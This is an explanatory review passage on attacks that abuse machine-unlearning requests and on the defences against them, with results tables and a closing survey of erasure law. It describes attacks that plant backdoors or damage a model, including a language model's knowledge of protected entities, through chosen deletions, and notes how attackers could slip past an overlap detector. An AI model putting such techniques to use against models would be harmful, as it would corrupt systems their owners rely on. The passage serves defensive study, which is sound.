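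The owner then follows random paths through this network, favouring the strongest links, and uses the model to turn the links into questions and answers. Questions about the named person become the forget set, and those about closely related people become a second set that specifies what the unlearning algorithm should preserve.

The paper tested MAGE on RWKU, a benchmark of real famous people. With NPO as the unlearning algorithm, the scores were:

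| Source of the forget set | Knowledge of the named person | Knowledge of related people | General quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Questions built from Wikipedia with GPT-4 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

MAGE made the model forget much more about the named person, but also about everything else. The model's score on a separate multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed, falling from 0.424 to 0.412, so an owner who used only that test would have missed most of the damage.

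The method prevents the requester from controlling the wording of forget texts, which Ren and colleagues exploited by inserting "please". It also prevents the requester from picking individual records. But it wouldn't stop Li and colleagues' proxy attack, because that attacker only chooses which entities to name. The owner still has to check that the requester is entitled to have that subject removed.

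### During the update

Another approach is to limit how much one request can change the model. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to manipulate a network-security model by requesting the deletion of benign data. The paper's update has an error bound that holds as long as a similarity measure, α, is high enough. The paper assumes that the attacker can't influence α, for example by submitting records designed to look highly correlated.

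A simpler limit is a cap on the size of the gradients. In the CIFAR-10 test by Jasiorski and colleagues, a cap of 1 preserved far more accuracy than a cap of 3, but tightening it to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 88.29% to 76.60%. An owner therefore can't assume that a smaller cap is always safer. The test deleted data at random and didn't check how much of it each model had forgotten.

Neither limit prevents attacks that survive full retraining, and the formal guarantees against those cover only small numbers of deletions or affected shards.

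Adding the loss on the retain set helps if the attack damages the model's performance on retained data. A well-made backdoor doesn't do this, since no retained image carries the trigger, and the retain loss can stay low while the backdoor works. The loss can also stay low when an attack targets one test input that has few close neighbours in the retain set.

An owner can also retrain from scratch once deletions pass a threshold, which discards any error that approximate updates have built up. If the owner of a CIFAR-10 model retrained after every 500 deletions, the mildest backdoor attack, with about 1,050 deletions, would trigger two retrainings. The attacker would then need a backdoor that either survived retraining, which nobody has shown, or worked with the few deletions made since the last retraining. But an attacker with 5,000 images could force the owner to retrain ten times, so the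 owner would get partial protection in exchange for higher computing costs.

### Looking for unusual gradients

The most direct defence against malicious unlearning requests comes from the 2023 paper by Qian and colleagues, whose attacker asks the owner to replace training images with slightly altered versions. For the updated model to put a target x_s in the attacker's class y_s, the altered images have to imitate the training signal that the target would give if it carried that label:

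∇ℓ((x_s, y_s), θ_u) ≈ average of ∇ℓ(z, θ_u) over the altered images z.

This tends to make the gradients of the altered images unlike those of other images in their class. The defence looks for such outliers in four steps:

1. Compute the loss gradient of every training image at the updated model.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real images picked so that the total distance from every image's gradient to that of its nearest medoid is as small as possible.
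3. Identify the isolated medoids, presumably those with few or no other images near them.
4. Unlearn these images with an existing algorithm.

Finding the best medoids is computationally intractable, so the defence adds them one at a time, then swaps them for other images until no swap helps. To save time, it estimates the distances from random samples.

The SISA results below are for CIFAR-10, with three of five shards under attack. The other results are for Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish.

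| Unlearning method | Images altered | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.89% | 74.17% |
| SISA | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.19% | 71.09% |
| First-order | 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.60% | 82.73% |
| First-order | 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.09% | 80.50% |
| UnrollSGD | 4% | 62.5% | 0% | 88.69% | 83.25% |
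| UnrollSGD | 10% | 100% | 0% | 74.91% | 82.62% |

The defence stopped nearly every attack. Qian and colleagues say that it also maintains accuracy, but on Dogfish accuracy fell by five to six percentage points when the attacker had altered 4% of the images. The defence probably removed some useful images along with the malicious ones. Isolated records can also be genuine examples of rare cases, which may be the most important ones for training a model. With SISA, accuracy rose by about ten points, but the reason is unclear because the experiment didn't include a control that removed the same number of ordinary images.

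These results don't apply to selection attacks. The defence can find the altered images that a replacement request leaves in the training data, but a selection attack leaves only genuine images. An owner could look for unusual gradients among the records in the request, but this would also flag people with unusual data, who have the same right to deletion as everyone else.

### Replacing what was deleted

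Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", in which the owner keeps some records in reserve and trains on the ones most similar to those deleted. This might help against selection attacks, which work less well when the training data contain many similar records. In the main experiment, the owner set aside 30% of the original training data.

After Fisher unlearning of 25 deer images, one CIFAR-10 model was 66.76% accurate. One pass of further training raised this to 90.13%, and three passes raised it to 91.41%, slightly above the 90.97% for full retraining. But these figures are the best of five setups. The setup that used no spares gave the best result in two of the six main comparisons after the longer training, so much of the recovery comes from training on the retain set again.

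In a harder test, influence unlearning of the worst 25 MNIST images had left a model with 11.71% accuracy. Five passes of healing raised accuracy to 87.73% with the most similar spare images and 92.65% with randomly chosen ones. Jasiorski and colleagues measured only general accuracy, so it's unknown whether healing would remove a backdoor or correct one targeted prediction.

Healing also works partly by restoring what the deletion removed. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that it suits owners who want to meet a formal requirement rather than remove the knowledge itself. Replacing a deleted photograph of a deer with one of a different deer may be harmless, but replacing a deleted photograph of a person with a near-duplicate could defeat the purpose of the request.

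### Repairing a language model

Li and colleagues built a defence against their proxy attack. Before each update, the owner compares the model's internal representations of the entities in the unlearning request with its representations of entities on a protected list. After the update, the owner retrains the model on any protected entities that overlap with the request, while continuing to suppress the requested ones.

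The two aims conflict because the entities share representations. Let g_V be the gradient of the loss on the protected entities and g_U the gradient of the loss on the requested ones. If g_V · g_U is positive, restoring the protected entities would also restore the requested ones, so the defence replaces g_V with

g_V − (g_V · g_U / ‖g_U‖²) g_U.

For example, if g_V is (2, 1) and g_U is (1, 0), the defence uses (0, 1), which has no component along g_U. Another term in the objective pushes the two sets of representations apart.

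On LLaMA with gradient ascent, the attack reduced the model's score on demographic groups from 0.850 to 0.281. The repair raised it to 0.781, while the score on the requested entities rose only from 0.382 to 0.460. With general entities and NPO, however, the score on the requested entities had fallen from 0.830 to 0.294, and the repair raised it to 0.585, undoing more than half of the deletion that the owner had agreed to carry out.

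The test also favours the defence. The attacker chose proxies with the same overlap detector as the defence, set to the same threshold of 0.9, so the defence was certain to flag every target. An attacker who knew this could look for pairs just below the threshold.

### Testing the new model, and going back

Tests on held-out inputs work best when the owner compares the model before and after each update and doesn't release the new version until it passes. A general accuracy test can catch widespread damage, but it won't detect a backdoor or a change to a single prediction. It also won't detect the 2025 attack by Qian and colleagues, which changes the model's confidence but not its predicted labels, so the owner would have to test calibration as well.

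Language models need a much wider range of tests. Li and colleagues tried flagging a protected entity when the score for the model's answer fell by at least 0.3, to 0.5 or below. With one question per entity, this missed 25% to 35% of the entities the overlap detector had marked as at risk, and with three it missed 5% to 18%. Some of the unflagged entities may not have been damaged, so these figures are upper limits on the share of damaged entities missed.

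To find a backdoor, an owner can search for a pattern that makes the model assign images of every kind to one class. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, recover a planted trigger this way and then make the model unlearn it. Many such searches assume that a planted trigger is much smaller than the patterns that can fool an untampered model. The trigger in the attack without poisoning may not stand out, because it is an optimised pattern that can cover the whole image. Comparing the best patterns from before and after the update would be more informative, since a sudden increase in success would suggest that the update created the backdoor.

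If a test fails, the owner can go back to the previous model, but that model still contains the data the owner has to delete. Rollback is therefore only a stopgap while the owner retrains from scratch or tries a more careful update.

No test of the gradient defence, healing or the language-model repair used an attacker who had planned around the defence. Muhammed Shafi K.P. and colleagues warn that standard defences against adversarial attacks often fail once attackers adapt. Formal guarantees avoid this problem because they cover every attacker who meets their assumptions, including one who knows how the defence works.

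### What the law requires of trained models

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have personal data about them erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. One is that they have withdrawn their consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. The article doesn't mention trained models, so how it applies to them depends largely on whether a model itself contains personal data.

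The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case. If they find that an owner developed a model unlawfully, they can order remedies as severe as deleting the whole model. The opinion doesn't require any particular unlearning algorithm.

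An amendment to California's privacy law, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This strengthens the argument that deletion duties apply to models, but the amendment doesn't specify how an owner should change a model. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which must start processing these requests in August 2026.

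### Whether owners unlearn on request

A selection attack works only if the model's owner changes the model in response to individual requests. Cianfarani and Cohen wrote in October 2026 that unlearning methods were not yet suitable for large-scale deployment, and they discuss deletion from a model's weights as something people may one day be able to request.

As less demanding alternatives, owners can filter the model's output, or delete the record from their database and leave it out of the next model they train. The privacy group noyb reported in a 2024 complaint that OpenAI could block information about a person whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong, but could not correct the date. A filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so a selection attack can't work through it. An owner who waits for the next full training run is exposed only to attacks that survive retraining, and the attacker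 also has to predict the effect of any new data and changes to the model.

### How much data an attacker could hold

Some invented but plausible cases show who might hold the 10% to 50% of the training data that Liu and colleagues gave their attacker:

| Attacker | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| One user with 200 photographs, in a set of 10 million | 0.002% |
| 1,000 such users acting together | 2% |
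| One of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data | 10% |
| One of a million phones with equal amounts of data | 0.0001% |

An attack would need 5,000 of these users to reach the lowest share in the experiments. A group that large would be hard to keep secret, although one person might reach that share with many fake accounts. Small datasets are more exposed. In the study of 649 secondary-school students, a tenth of the data would come from about 65 people, few enough to organise in one school.

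The hospitals and phones could belong to a federated system, and a hospital could easily hold 10% of that system's data. But a participant that computes its own updates could also tamper with them directly, which would probably be easier than looking for harmful deletions.

The right to erasure belongs to the people the data describe, so a hospital with 10% of the records can't use its patients' rights to choose which records to delete. Any power to withdraw records would have to come from the hospital's contract with the model's owner, who could use the same contract to limit how many records the hospital may withdraw at once.
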